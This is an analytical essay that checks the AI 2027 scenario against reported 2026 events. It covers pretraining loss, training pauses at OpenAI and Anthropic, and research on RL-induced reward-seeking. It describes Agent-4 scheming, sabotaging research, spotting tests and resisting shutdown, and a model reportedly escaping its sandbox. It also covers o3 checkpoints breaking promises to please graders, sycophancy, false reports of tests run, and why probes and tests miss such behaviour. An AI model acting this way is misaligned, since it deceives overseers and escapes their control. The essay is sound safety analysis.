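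The scenario's apparent reason for giving up on new pretraining runs is that a 150-day run would leave the model badly out of date. This reason is weaker for smaller runs, which finish sooner. The table scales the 150-day estimate down to smaller runs in the same datacenters.

| Training run | FLOP | Days in OpenBrain's datacenters |
|---|---|---|
| Most Claude models released in 2026 | Under 10²⁶ | Under 1.5 |
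| Agent-0 | 10²⁷ | 15 |
| Agent-1 | 4 × 10²⁷ | 60 |
| Early version of Agent-2 | 10²⁸ | 150 |

When research moves at ten times the normal pace, a model that takes a day and a half to train is only about two weeks of normal progress out of date by the time it's ready. Anthropic wouldn't put that much hardware into one run, but on a tenth of OpenBrain's computers the run would take 15 days, and the model would be about five months behind. A company with such efficient methods could keep pretraining new models while research moved very fast.

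### What pretraining loss measures

Most of the public evidence about recent pretraining comes from loss figures that OpenAI and Anthropic published within two weeks of each other. To measure the loss, a company gives a base model some text that it hasn't seen in training. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. If the text has N tokens and xₜ is the token at position t, the loss is

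L = −(1/N) Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

The loss is low when the model gives high probabilities to the tokens that come next. With natural logarithms, a model that always gives the right token a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69, and a model that always gives it one quarter has a loss of 1.39. Raising e to the power of the loss gives the perplexity, which is 2 for the first model and 4 for the second. A model with a perplexity of 4 is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens.

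OpenAI's series starts with a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.91 for GPT-4, as overfeed.news reported. GPT-6.2 Astra has a loss of 0.761. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity fell from about 2.7 for GPT-3.5 to about 2.1 for Astra. This small drop over four years may understate the improvement, because much of any program is easy to guess, such as a closing bracket, and a small change in the average can hide a large one on the difficult tokens.

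Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, thinks loss tracks something fundamental. He thinks the other techniques for building AI systems mostly use intelligence that comes from training a very good compressor. Prediction and compression are equivalent because a good predictor can give likely text a short code. A token with a probability of one half needs one bit, and one with a probability of one eighth needs three. Kaplan also calls loss an excellent research tool because it helps predict how strong a model will be after pretraining.

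Each company measures loss on its own code, so comparing Anthropic's 0.225 with OpenAI's 0.732 is not useful, although oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) explains that the slopes of the two curves can be compared. A company could also lower its loss by training on more code that resembles its own, without improving as much elsewhere.

*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example of how the measure can fail. A very capable model that never used the letter Z would have an infinite loss, because the formula takes the logarithm of zero whenever a Z appears in the text. Anyone would notice that trick, but subtler ones, such as an odd change in how the model splits text into tokens, might go undetected. Such tricks matter more for a legal limit than for the historical record, since OpenAI had little reason to distort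 its loss before anyone proposed a limit.

### Where the gains came from

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted two straight lines to the loss of OpenAI's models, with a break in February 2026. For years before the break, the loss fell by about 0.022 a year. Afterward it fell by about 0.156 a year, roughly seven times as fast. It fell from 0.902 for o3 in April 2025 to 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, a drop that would have taken more than six years at the earlier rate.

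Pretraining loss doesn't depend on RL, so OpenAI must have changed its pretraining, either by starting new runs or by continuing old ones with better data and methods. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (2026), the researcher Sebastian Raschka welcomed the figures from the secretive company as support for the view that pretraining had not reached a plateau.

Better methods probably explain much of the improvement. Tenobrus, a commenter whom thezvi quotes, wrote that much of the acceleration in AI research seemed to come from using computing power more efficiently, not simply from having more. McCandlish's figure supports this for Anthropic, whose models improved quickly on fairly small runs. OpenAI's loss figures don't distinguish the effect of better methods from that of larger runs.

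But a model with a lower loss isn't always more capable. The table compares OpenAI models on Anthropic's capability index, using oaoage's figures.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |

GPT-4.5, OpenAI's largest model at its release, scored 10 points more than GPT-4o. OpenAI's o3 had almost the same loss as GPT-4o but scored 22 points more, largely because RL had taught it to reason at length before answering. When *AI 2027* came out in April 2025, the most recent evidence therefore suggested that RL on an existing base model could achieve more than a huge new pretraining run, so it was reasonable to expect RL to take over.

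By late 2026, both pretraining and post-training mattered at Anthropic. The company's August internal model and Fable 5.2 have nearly the same loss, but Fable 5.2 scores 3.6 points higher. Better post-training probably explains much of that difference, though the models may also differ in size. The November internal model has a clearly lower loss and scores 6.9 points higher than Fable 5.2. So very roughly two thirds of the 10.5-point gain between August and November came with a lower loss. Some of that two thirds may have come from better RL, but new pretraining was clearly still a main source of progress.

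According to overfeed.news, Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, linked a loss of about 0.76 to the company's first groundbreaking results in mathematics and expected further "transformative capabilities" between 0.70 and 0.68. Another wave of fundamental advances in pretraining could arrive as soon as 2027. OpenAI's best internal model had a loss of 0.732 in November. If loss kept falling at the 2026 rate, the company would reach 0.70 in about two and a half months and 0.68 in about four, both before the June in which OpenBrain gives up on new runs. A company that believed this forecast would have little reason to give up on new runs as OpenBrain does.

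Larsen, one of the scenario's authors, and colleagues still find it plausible that today's pretrained models are good enough for post-training alone to produce a Superhuman AI Researcher, their milestone for AI that could replace a company's best human researchers. They admit that nobody knows how much further progress in post-training depends on better base models. If post-training is enough, OpenBrain's plan would work, and real companies kept pretraining because it was a faster or cheaper way to get the same result.

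A safety agreement could also push companies toward that plan. Pachocki proposed that developers adopt common limits, based partly on pretraining loss, and not cross them until they can better understand and monitor AI behavior. Kaplan objected, oaoage reports, that a cap on loss would shift effort toward RL, which could be more dangerous. The result would resemble OpenBrain's June decision to do a great deal of RL on existing base models instead of training stronger ones, but the cause would be a promise to slow down rather than a shortage of computing.

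### Stops at OpenAI and a late start at Anthropic

OpenAI interrupted its training first, stopping RL for two weeks in the summer of 2026 on its latest models intended for deployment. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gave two reasons for greater caution: a security incident involving the model-sharing site Hugging Face, and early signs that Astra might have critical hacking abilities. Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reported that the company was pausing frontier training efforts and moving resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it.

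These events show that an accident can stop RL at a leading company for much longer than a day. The OpenBrain scenario has no comparable stop during Agent-2's training, although the company's agents are supposed to be able to survive outside its control. The events don't refute the prediction of unbroken training from January 2027, which wasn't due yet.

Anthropic planned its interruption. In September 2026, the company's CEO, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers had to slow the growth of AI capabilities so that work on the risks could keep up. On November 30, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company had decided that the next generation needed better alignment and better protection against weight theft than the company could yet provide.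 Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision.

Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that Anthropic would start pretraining its next frontier Claude model in January at the earliest. Smaller-scale research continued in the meantime, and customers could use the same models as before. Rojas (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Anthropic was also moving more than 100 technical employees from RL, pretraining and inference (running finished models) to alignment and other projects. This was the only part of the announcement that clearly affected RL, and it reduced the number of people working on RL without halting the work.

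Anthropic's schedule differs from the one in *AI 2027*, where OpenBrain has finished pretraining Agent-2 by January 2027 and is training it with RL indefinitely. Anthropic planned to start a new pretraining run that month.

Amodei also announced that after Anthropic trains a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model for research on making future models more capable. He called this an experiment and suggested that the law should require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first. The wait is meant to slow a loop in which each AI model helps build the next. Between August and November 2026, Anthropic produced a stronger internal model every month or two, so a 14-day wait would take up roughly a quarter to half of each interval.

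### Why six weeks might cost three days

The AI Futures Project estimated that Anthropic's six-week delay of a pretraining run would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) stresses that Anthropic did not stop its research and development during the delay, and adds that the group's model probably underestimates the effect slightly.

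The delay would slow progress much more if the computers and researchers sat idle. Instead, researchers can use the six weeks to find better algorithms, test them on small models and prepare better data. When the run starts in January, it can use what they have learned since November, so it should produce a better model than a November run would have. Larsen and colleagues describe a similar problem with limits on loss. If companies keep discovering improvements that they aren't yet allowed to use, the improvements accumulate and can bring very quick progress once the limit is lifted.

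The main loss is that researchers have to work with the older model for longer, and this loss can be small. Suppose the new model would make research 6% faster than the old one. A 42-day delay would then lose about 2.5 days' work. If the new model would instead double the pace of research, the same delay would lose 42 days' work. The group's forecasting model is more complicated than this, but there too a delay loses only the extra work the new model would have contributed.

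The 14-day wait is shorter, but it would apply repeatedly. If Anthropic kept to it throughout the period of rapid AI-driven progress, Lifland's median estimate is that it would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. For the wait of 60 to 90 days, the estimates are about two months for the first milestone and three and a half to five months for the second.

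*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same forecasting model and estimates that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126 days. The delays are fairly short because researchers keep using the best model already in use, which is only slightly weaker than the one on hold. Both are shorter than the year or two Amodei had hoped in September to gain.

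All these figures come from one model of how AI speeds up AI research, and Lifland warns that they are medians of very wide distributions. The six-week delay would matter more if new pretrained models matter more for research than that model assumes. The recent fall in loss gives some reason to think they do, but the forecast would have to be wrong by a factor of about 15 for the delay to set progress back by the full six weeks.

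### Critics and defenders

Amodei argued that six weeks is a lot when the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. By waiting, Anthropic may therefore lose a good part of its lead while barely changing when dangerous AI arrives, since other companies can continue. The decision is a fairly large sacrifice to show that a company can wait, and Amodei hopes that competitors will copy Anthropic's safety practices.

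Critics mostly thought it was too little. Olle Häggström, a mathematical statistician, had compared AI development to driving fast through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where the sensible thing is to stop the car. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) complained that the new essay barely touches the brake. He assumes, optimistically, that six more generations of Claude separate the start of runaway self-improvement from critical abilities. Waiting 14 days for each generation would then delay those abilities by at most 84 days, and by less if research continues during the waits.

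The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected to the strategy behind the delay, in which Anthropic aims to lead the field so that others will imitate its safety standards. He argued in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) that this also encourages a race toward superintelligence, and that the standards are still far too low. Lifland called Amodei's essay a step in the right direction but wanted companies to pause AI research and development as soon as possible while governments tried to negotiate an international slowdown. Amodei rejected a pause as impossible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

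Some LessWrong commenters defended the announcement under *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). RogerDearnaley pointed out that Anthropic was also moving staff to safety work and improving its security, both of which are costly. He or she also thought it rational for Anthropic to ask everyone to slow down without stopping on its own, if it believed its rivals would handle the technology less safely.

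Another commenter, Archimedes, suspected that Anthropic might not be making a real sacrifice. It could have just finished pretraining a set of models and be using the time and compute for post-training, as it would have done anyway. Kaplan's figures are compatible with this, because they include an internal model from November with the lowest loss in the series. They don't show what Anthropic had originally scheduled for that month. A third commenter thought an insider would expose a fake delay, now that Anthropic's CEO had made such a public statement.

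### Waiting when training never stops

A company can postpone a pretraining run only if the run has a distinct start, so Anthropic's announcement is good evidence that, in November 2026, the company still made at least its next generation of models in separate runs. The announcement isn't evidence about whether Anthropic kept training its existing models with RL. It could have run RL on the November model every day through December, started using a new checkpoint each morning, and still kept its promise to begin pretraining in January.

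The 14-day wait is harder to apply to a model that never finishes training. Suppose Anthropic updated an agent's weights every day in January 2027. It could count each day's checkpoint as a new model and hold it for two weeks, so capability researchers would start using the January 6 version on January 20. They would still get new weights every day, as OpenBrain's staff do, but those weights would be two weeks old. Or the company could decide that one day's training never advances the frontier, and the wait might never begin. Lifland's estimate for the 60-to-90-day wait makes the more generous assumption that every incremental improvement counts as a new model.

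## Does the account of goal change need unbroken training?

In *AI 2027*, endless training is dangerous mainly because of how it changes the agents' goals. OpenBrain tries to build an honest, obedient assistant, but by September 2027 it has Agent-4, which schemes against the company. A box headed "Alignment over time" explains the change in seven stages. *AI 2027* presents these stages as a best guess and notes that researchers disagree about which goals such systems would develop. The stages are still specific enough to show where the story depends on continual updates to the weights.

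### How Agent-4 comes to oppose its makers

In pretraining, the model learns to imitate all sorts of authors, so it has no settled character. OpenBrain then trains it to act as a helpful, harmless and honest assistant. The model learns to do this and comes to treat that description as its own identity.

Next, OpenBrain trains the model on agentic tasks, where honesty sometimes prevents a high score. The model's idea of honesty can shift so that a convenient turn of phrase no longer counts as a lie, or the model can start to accept lying when a task requires it. The model might also gather information or flatter people, at first because this helps it be a good assistant. Working through that reason every time takes computation, so training gradually removes the reasoning and leaves the habit, and the model ends up wanting these things for their own sake.

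OpenBrain deploys Agent-3 with these flaws. Agent-3 is honest only about things its training could check, but it isn't plotting against anyone. Agent-4 starts as a copy of Agent-3, and OpenBrain trains it mostly for skill, while copies of both models grade its work and conduct. The graders can't reliably tell good conduct from conduct that only looks good. By the end of training, Agent-4 wants to keep doing AI research, gain knowledge and influence, and avoid shutdown. It understands that OpenBrain wants something else.

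| Stage | What happens to the goals | Are the weights changing? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Pretraining | The model has no settled goals | Yes |
| 2. Alignment training of Agent-3 | It takes on the identity of an honest assistant | Yes |
| 3. Agent-task training of Agent-3 | The training distorts that identity | Yes |
| 4. Agent-3 at work | It keeps its flawed values | Yes, through further RL, but the box describes no resulting change in goals |
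| 5. Training of Agent-4 | Further distortion turns it against OpenBrain | Yes |
| 6. Agent-4 at work | It sabotages research that could expose or replace it | Not stated |
| 7. Testing of Agent-4 | It recognizes the tests and behaves well | Not stated |

Every goal change in the box happens during a training stage, and none requires the model to be in use at the same time.

### Fixed versions instead of daily updates

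Suppose OpenBrain kept its training exactly the same but gave its researchers new weights only once every two months. If θ₀ is the first checkpoint, researchers with daily updates use θ₀, θ₁, θ₂ and so on, while researchers with fixed versions use θ₀ for 60 days and then switch to θ₆₀, which continues from θ₀'s weights. As long as the training data come from the training cluster, θ₆₀ is the same model in both cases. Training would therefore distort Agent-3's honesty just as before, and Agent-4 would have the same goals.

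This no longer holds if the training data come from real work, as some of Agent-4's do. One copy of Agent-4 might exaggerate an early result, get more computers because of it, and then succeed. With daily training on real work, the next day's model would be slightly more likely to exaggerate, and its work would add more such examples to the data. With fixed versions, that tendency would stay the same for two months, and engineers could look for dishonest successes before using the records for training.

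A slower schedule weakens this feedback but doesn't remove it. Cursor's Composer learned tricks for avoiding penalties while being retrained every few hours, but OpenAI's GPT-4o update was an ordinary fixed version, and users' ratings still pushed it toward sycophancy.

The box also gives a reason why more training might change an agent's goals less. Agent-3 has arguably learned to do whatever looks good to OpenBrain, regardless of what OpenBrain intends. An agent like that behaves well in training whatever its goals are, so the rewards don't favor one set of goals over another. *AI 2027* compares it to a teenager who nods along to a parent's lectures on politics and keeps the same opinions. That is hard to reconcile with the next stage, in which Agent-4's goals keep changing. The most likely explanation is that Agent-4 gets new training environments and learning algorithms, which reward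 different things. OpenBrain could also introduce those in a single block of training.

### What a new version inherits

Agent-4 has Agent-3's flaws from the start because it begins with Agent-3's weights. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe mathematically how such a flaw can grow during RL. They call any measurable property of a model's outputs a trait. An example would be claiming to have run tests that the model never ran. Let s be 1 for an attempt with this false claim and 0 for any other attempt, and let T be the average of s. Let ω be the factor by which one update changes an attempt's probability. The change in T is then

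ΔT = E[ω s] − E[s] = Cov(ω, s)

where E is the average over the old model's attempts and Cov is the covariance, which is positive when the update favors attempts with the trait. This is a simple form of the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how a trait spreads from one generation to the next. (The full equation has a second term for traits inside the network, whose scores can change even when the output stays the same.)

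Suppose 20% of attempts contain the false claim, and an update makes those attempts 10% more likely because the grader tends to accept the claim. Then E[ω s] is 0.22, so the share rises to 22%. If no attempts contain the claim, both terms are zero and the share stays at zero.

Training can spread a trait that the grader doesn't reward, as long as the trait tends to appear in attempts that score well for another reason. Soubki and colleagues first checked this in a small artificial system with 512 prompts and 16 possible answers to each. They rewarded only the quality of an answer, but a trait that tended to accompany good answers spread, and one that tended to accompany poor answers declined. They then trained a language model with half a billion weights on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each question came with a user's hint, which was right between 10% and 90% of the time depending on the run,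 and the reward depended only on whether the model chose the correct answer. The equation closely accounted for changes in how easily a wrong hint swayed the model. This result supports the equation, though a model this small can't show how a complicated set of goals would develop.

If OpenBrain continues from the old weights, the next version starts with false claims in 22% of its attempts, whether or not anyone ever used the old version. If it goes back to the base model instead, false claims would probably start out rare but not absent, because a language model gives almost any text at least a tiny probability. Similar training could then make them common again. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* explores how much the starting point matters, including through "rich-get-richer dynamics", in which RL strengthens what is already common.

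Real companies may break this inheritance fairly often. Anthropic's three unreleased models from August to November 2026 had different pretraining losses, so each may have been post-trained from a new base model. That would make it harder for distortions to build up over several versions as they do between Agent-3 and Agent-4, unless the older models passed them on by writing or grading the new model's training data.

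The last step in the story doesn't need inherited weights. Agent-5 has a very different architecture from Agent-4. Agent-4 plans to pass on its aims by doing the research that produces Agent-5, so that the new model serves Agent-4 while seeming to follow OpenBrain's rules.

### Tests that expire and tests that miss

Unbroken training does make an agent harder to test, because each day's update makes earlier results outdated. Small changes can also accumulate without showing up in any comparison between one day's model and the next.

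Suppose a model misreports a failed experiment in 1% of attempts, and each day's training raises the odds of this by 3%. After one day, the rate is about 1.03%, and by the usual statistical standards it would take well over a million trials of each version to detect the difference. After 60 days, the rate is about 5.6%, and a few hundred trials of each would be enough. A developer who compared each new checkpoint only with the previous day's would probably miss this drift, but could catch it by comparing with a checkpoint from months earlier.

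Fixed versions give testers time with a single model. If Anthropic keeps to its 14-day wait, its testers can use that time. OpenAI's reported decision to scrap GPT-6.1 Astra suggests that such testing sometimes works.

But testing every version helps only if the tests can find the problem. Suppose a test has an 80% chance of exposing a scheming model. If the misses were independent, five scheming versions in a row would all pass only about one time in 3,000. If the misses have a common cause, though, the last four versions may pass for the same reason the first did.

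The misses do have a common cause in *AI 2027*. OpenBrain's test situations are shorter and simpler than Agent-4's normal work, so Agent-4 recognizes them. Tests on single copies would also miss its wish to survive, which only large groups of copies have. Individual copies don't mind being shut down, which happens all the time in their research.

The safety team still finds warning signs. When it adds random noise to Agent-4, the model gets better at some alignment tasks, as though the noise were disrupting deliberate sabotage. Probes, which look for signs of particular thoughts in the network's activity, detect a suspicious amount of thinking about deception. But the probes produce false alarms, and OpenBrain's leaders are reluctant to stop while a Chinese competitor is two months behind. Out-of-date results do not contribute to this failure. If OpenBrain had frozen Agent-4's weights for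 a month, the team could have run more tests, but it would have faced the same weaknesses in its methods and the same pressure to continue.

### Four checkpoints of o3

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) directly measures something like the distortion in Agent-3's training. The researchers, from OpenAI and the safety organization Apollo Research, compared four checkpoints from one RL run of OpenAI's o3. The run focused on capabilities and included no safety training. They tested whether the model did what its users and developers wanted or what it believed the grader would reward. The two usually coincide, so the researchers had to create a conflict between them.

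They did this by training copies of each checkpoint on thousands of invented memos, news articles and other documents. In one set, OpenAI's automatic grader preferred one way of building a list in Python and users preferred another. They trained a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. The researchers always gave the two parties opposite preferences because, in early trials, models that learned what one party wanted tended to assume that the others agreed.

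Let R₁ be how often a model used a style when it believed that the grader liked it and the other party didn't, and R₂ how often it used the same style when it believed the reverse. The researchers measured the gap as

Δ = ln[R₁ / (1 − R₁)] − ln[R₂ / (1 − R₂)]

so a positive number means that the model sided with the grader. Rates of 60% and 40%, for instance, give a gap of about 0.81, and equal rates give zero. The logarithms make it easier to compare a rare style with a common one.

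The experiment covered three coding styles and four parties: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, European Union law. Covering every pairing in both directions took 36 trained copies of each checkpoint, which the researchers tested on 14 sets of coding tasks. On average, later checkpoints sided more with the grader against each of the other three parties. The gaps between those three changed much less, so the model hadn't simply become more responsive to everyone's supposed preferences. The trend was clear on short Python problems and on a task that involved keeping a promise. It was weaker and more mixed on two other sets, one of which used ordinary programming exercises for agents.

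Quotation marks and list styles are harmless, so Højmark and colleagues also tested a conflict over honesty. In the promise task, a model must promise its supervisor not to use a particular editing tool, then choose between keeping the promise and completing the job.

| Checkpoint | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewarded completing tasks | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
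|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

In both conditions, the documents described OpenAI's leadership as preferring the opposite. The effect of the grader's supposed wishes grew from 16 percentage points to 78. The late checkpoint had already broken its promise at close to the 87% rate before this extra training, so the larger effect came from the documents that made honesty seem rewarding. A second task, about falsifying reports, showed the same pattern.

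These results support the Agent-3 stage, in which task training shifts the model toward whatever looks good to its graders. They also show that this can happen within a single RL run, with no daily deployment and no training on live use. They provide much less support for the Agent-4 stage. The measurement doesn't distinguish a model that seeks approval for its own sake from one that seeks it to protect some other goal, and neither motive amounts to an organized plan against the developer.

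The o3 that OpenAI released wasn't one of these checkpoints, and the experiment can't show whether safety training would have stopped the trend. The conflicts were also artificial, since the researchers had to instill false beliefs in the models, which may have changed them in other ways. Most of the tasks were short, and the trend comes from one run of one model family.

*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) applied the method to Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after RL, and did not replicate the effect. RL may not have made Olmo a reward-seeker, but Højmark and colleagues, who needed many attempts to get the method working reliably, had warned that a negative result on a new model could also come from poorly tuned documents or training.

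### Variety and duration

If RL can make a model care more about its grader, some kinds of RL should do so more than others. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and co-authors from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. *Physics of RL*, which uses a mathematical toy model, hypothesizes that RL on more diverse tasks makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge.

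Suppose, for example, that a company spreads 100,000 attempts evenly over 1,000 kinds of task. A trick that works on only one kind can earn rewards in at most 100 attempts, whereas a habit of guessing what the grader wants could help in all 100,000. If there were only one kind of task, the trick could help as often as the habit. In the toy model, enough variety in training can make reward-seeking dominant by the end, even when it is very rare at the start.

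If the hypothesis is right, the range of tasks is a separate risk from the length of the run. Agent-2 trains endlessly on a growing set of tasks, so the pressure toward reward-seeking would probably increase as new kinds of task arrived. But a company could create much of the same pressure by training a model on hundreds of environments for a planned three weeks, then stopping and releasing a fixed model.

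## How the authors graded and revised their forecasts

In February 2026, ten months after *AI 2027* came out, AI Futures graded its predictions for 2025. During 2025, the group's members had moved their forecasts to later dates. In 2026 they moved them earlier again, and by November they expected AI to take over AI research in 2027 after all. These forecasts don't cover how a company schedules its training, but some of the scenario's later training predictions, such as OpenBrain giving up giant training runs in June 2027, depend on how much AI has sped up research by then.

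### Progress in 2025 compared with the scenario

AI Futures graded its numerical predictions by comparing the actual pace of progress with the predicted pace. A pace of 1 means progress is on schedule. If the scenario has a number reaching some level in 12 months and it takes 18, the pace is about 0.67. Nobody could grade the story of Sable this way, because it has no dates.

The 15 individual predictions had a mean pace of 75% and a median of 84%, but AI Futures preferred a lower summary figure. Seven of the 15 were about computing power, which had grown mostly on schedule, so the group summarized each category first and then combined the categories. This gave 58% to 66%, or roughly 65%. The group argued that its main uncertainty is how capable a model gets from a given amount of computing, and that other measures track capability more directly. That's sensible, but the headline figure still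 depends a good deal on how the group sorted its predictions.

| Prediction | In *AI 2027* | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software bugs), mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualized revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's valuation reaches $500 billion | June 2025 | By October 2025 |
| Lead of the top American company over its rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

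Revenue was the strongest category, and the bug-repair benchmark was one of the weakest. The scenario expected scores on that benchmark to rise 13 points from 72%, but the best model gained 2.5.

AI software R&D uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up research to improve AI software, was also behind schedule, mainly because the starting point was corrected. After the scenario came out, METR published an experiment in which open-source developers took longer to complete tasks when they could use early-2025 AI tools. AI Futures lowered its estimate for early 2025, and its estimate for the end of the year was about the same as its original estimate for the beginning. There had been progress during the year, so the grade may be a little harsh.

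The grade for coding time horizons depends on which version of the forecast is used. METR gives models tasks that people have also done and rates each task by how long people needed. A model's 80% time horizon is the length of task at which it succeeds 80% of the time. Coding time horizons were growing at 1.04 times the pace expected in a central run of the April 2025 forecasting model, which is the forecast the group meant to publish. They were growing at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve it actually published, because that graph contained an error.

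The pace of progress also gives a rough way to adjust the scenario's dates. In *AI 2027*, the takeoff from automated coding to superintelligence lasts through 2027, from about 21 to about 32 months after the scenario's publication in April 2025. Dividing both numbers by 0.65 gives 32 and 49 months, which moves the takeoff to between late 2027 and mid-2029. AI Futures gave the same dates, then moved them to between mid-2028 and mid-2030 because it expected growth in computing and staff to slow.

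The same division would move Agent-2's daily updates from January to December 2027. This adjustment doesn't mean much, because a company can update a model daily without waiting for AI to reach a particular level of ability. Cursor was already replacing an autocomplete model's weights several times a day in 2025.

### What "frequently" meant

AI Futures judged that it had been right to call "finishes training" a misnomer. It cited OpenAI's probable reuse of one base model and increasingly frequent releases.

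A reader gave the same sentence only a B- to B because the scenario never defined "frequently". The reader had pictured something closer to continual learning, with the company retraining its model every day or week on new material from the internet. The reader wrote that, in practice, people were still waiting for the next Claude Sonnet model to "finish training" so that Anthropic could release it.

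One of the scenario's authors agreed with most of the reader's comments but not this one, replying that the scenario describes continual learning as happening in early 2027 and so does not predict it for the end of 2025.

Both grades are fair given what each side meant. The late-2025 sentence describes successive versions, which companies were certainly releasing. But the reply also makes the January 2027 entry harder to satisfy. If the authors meant that entry as a separate and stronger claim, another year of quick releases can't fulfill it.

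### Dates by author and milestone

The forecasts use several milestones, so a switch from one to another can look like a revision. The original forecasts used a superhuman coder, which is somewhat stronger than an Automated Coder (AC). The AC milestone is reached when a company would rather lose its human software engineers than its coding AI. A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) can replace the human researchers too. Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all mental work.

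When *AI 2027* was published, its authors' median dates were already later than 2027. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explains that Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion moved from 2027 to 2028 while the team was writing. The team kept the story in 2027 because that was still his most likely single year and changing it would have been annoying.

A critic in the LessWrong discussion *Comments on AI 2027* found the scenario's title odd because the published medians for a superhuman coder were 2028, 2030 and 2033. Someone replied that every forecaster's most likely year was roughly 2027, and that the people with the 2028 and 2033 medians hadn't written the scenario. Both sides had the numbers right, but the title alone doesn't tell readers that a forecaster can give 2027 a 20% chance, more than any other year, and still think the milestone will probably come later.

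| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median | Halstead's median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Intelligence explosion | 2028 | | |
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | | 2030 | |
| Winter 2025–26 | AC | Late 2029 | Early to mid-2032 | |
| April 2026 | AC | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | |
| August 2026 | AC | November 2027 | January 2030 | January 2029 |
| November 2026 | SAR | In 2027 | In 2027 | In 2027 |

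The April 2026 revision came from several smaller changes. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) adopted a new version of METR's time-horizon measurements and added results for newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6. Kokotajlo and Lifland also shortened their median estimates of how long time horizons take to double, from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months respectively. Kokotajlo was so impressed by Opus 4.6 that he also lowered the 80% time horizon he thought an AC would need, from three years to one.

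In a simplified calculation, such changes shorten the estimate by about two years, even though the model is the same. Suppose a model has a time horizon of one hour, and a working year is 2,000 hours. Reaching three working years takes about 12.6 doublings, or 69 months at 5.5 months each. Reaching one working year takes about 11 doublings, or 44 months at 4 months each. In the group's full forecast, Kokotajlo's median moved by about a year and a half.

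The August changes were smaller. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, wrote that their dates had become slightly earlier and their evidence better. They were still very uncertain. Lifland gave a 10% chance of an AC by June 2027 and a 10% chance that it would take until after October 2070. They also clarified that their forecasts assume companies go as fast as technically possible. Their earlier documentation had implied that the forecasts allowed for deliberate slowdowns, but they hadn't given this much thought, and some of them had not allowed for any.

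The change in November was much bigger. In August, Kokotajlo had given a 50% chance of an SAR before 2029. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) reported in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that all six of them expected an SAR in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development much. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance of TED-AI before 2028. Lifland had moved furthest. In August he had expected an AC in January 2030, and because an SAR also automates coding, that date must have become more than two years earlier.

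### The December 2025 model

The forecasts behind *AI 2027* extrapolated METR's time horizons or estimated how long AI would take to close the remaining gaps between benchmarks and real coding work. In December 2025, the group replaced them with a single model that runs from current AI to superintelligence. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) bases everything on effective compute,

E = C × S

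where C is the computing used for training and S is software efficiency. If better methods let a company reach the same ability with a tenth of the computing, S rises tenfold, and E rises as much as if the company had bought ten times as many chips.

The first stage of the model forecasts when an AC will arrive. It extends the time-horizon trend to a length the forecaster considers sufficient for an AC, then adjusts for three possibilities: growth in chips, money and staff may slow, AI may speed up the research, and each doubling of the time horizon may be easier than the last. Doublings may get easier because an AI that beats people at tasks of every length would have no finite time horizon.

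The second stage adds research taste, the skill of choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. Automated coding lets a company carry out experiments faster, but the company still has limited computing power to run them, so it also needs to choose better ones. The stage ends with an SAR, when AI's research taste matches that of the best human researcher.

The third stage depends on whether improvements in taste outpace the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. If the first doubling of AI's abilities takes six months and each later one takes 80% as long as the one before, even an endless series of doublings would fit into 30 months, though in reality some physical limit would stop the process. If each doubling instead took 20% longer than the last, progress would slow down unless the company found more computing power. The simulations include both outcomes.

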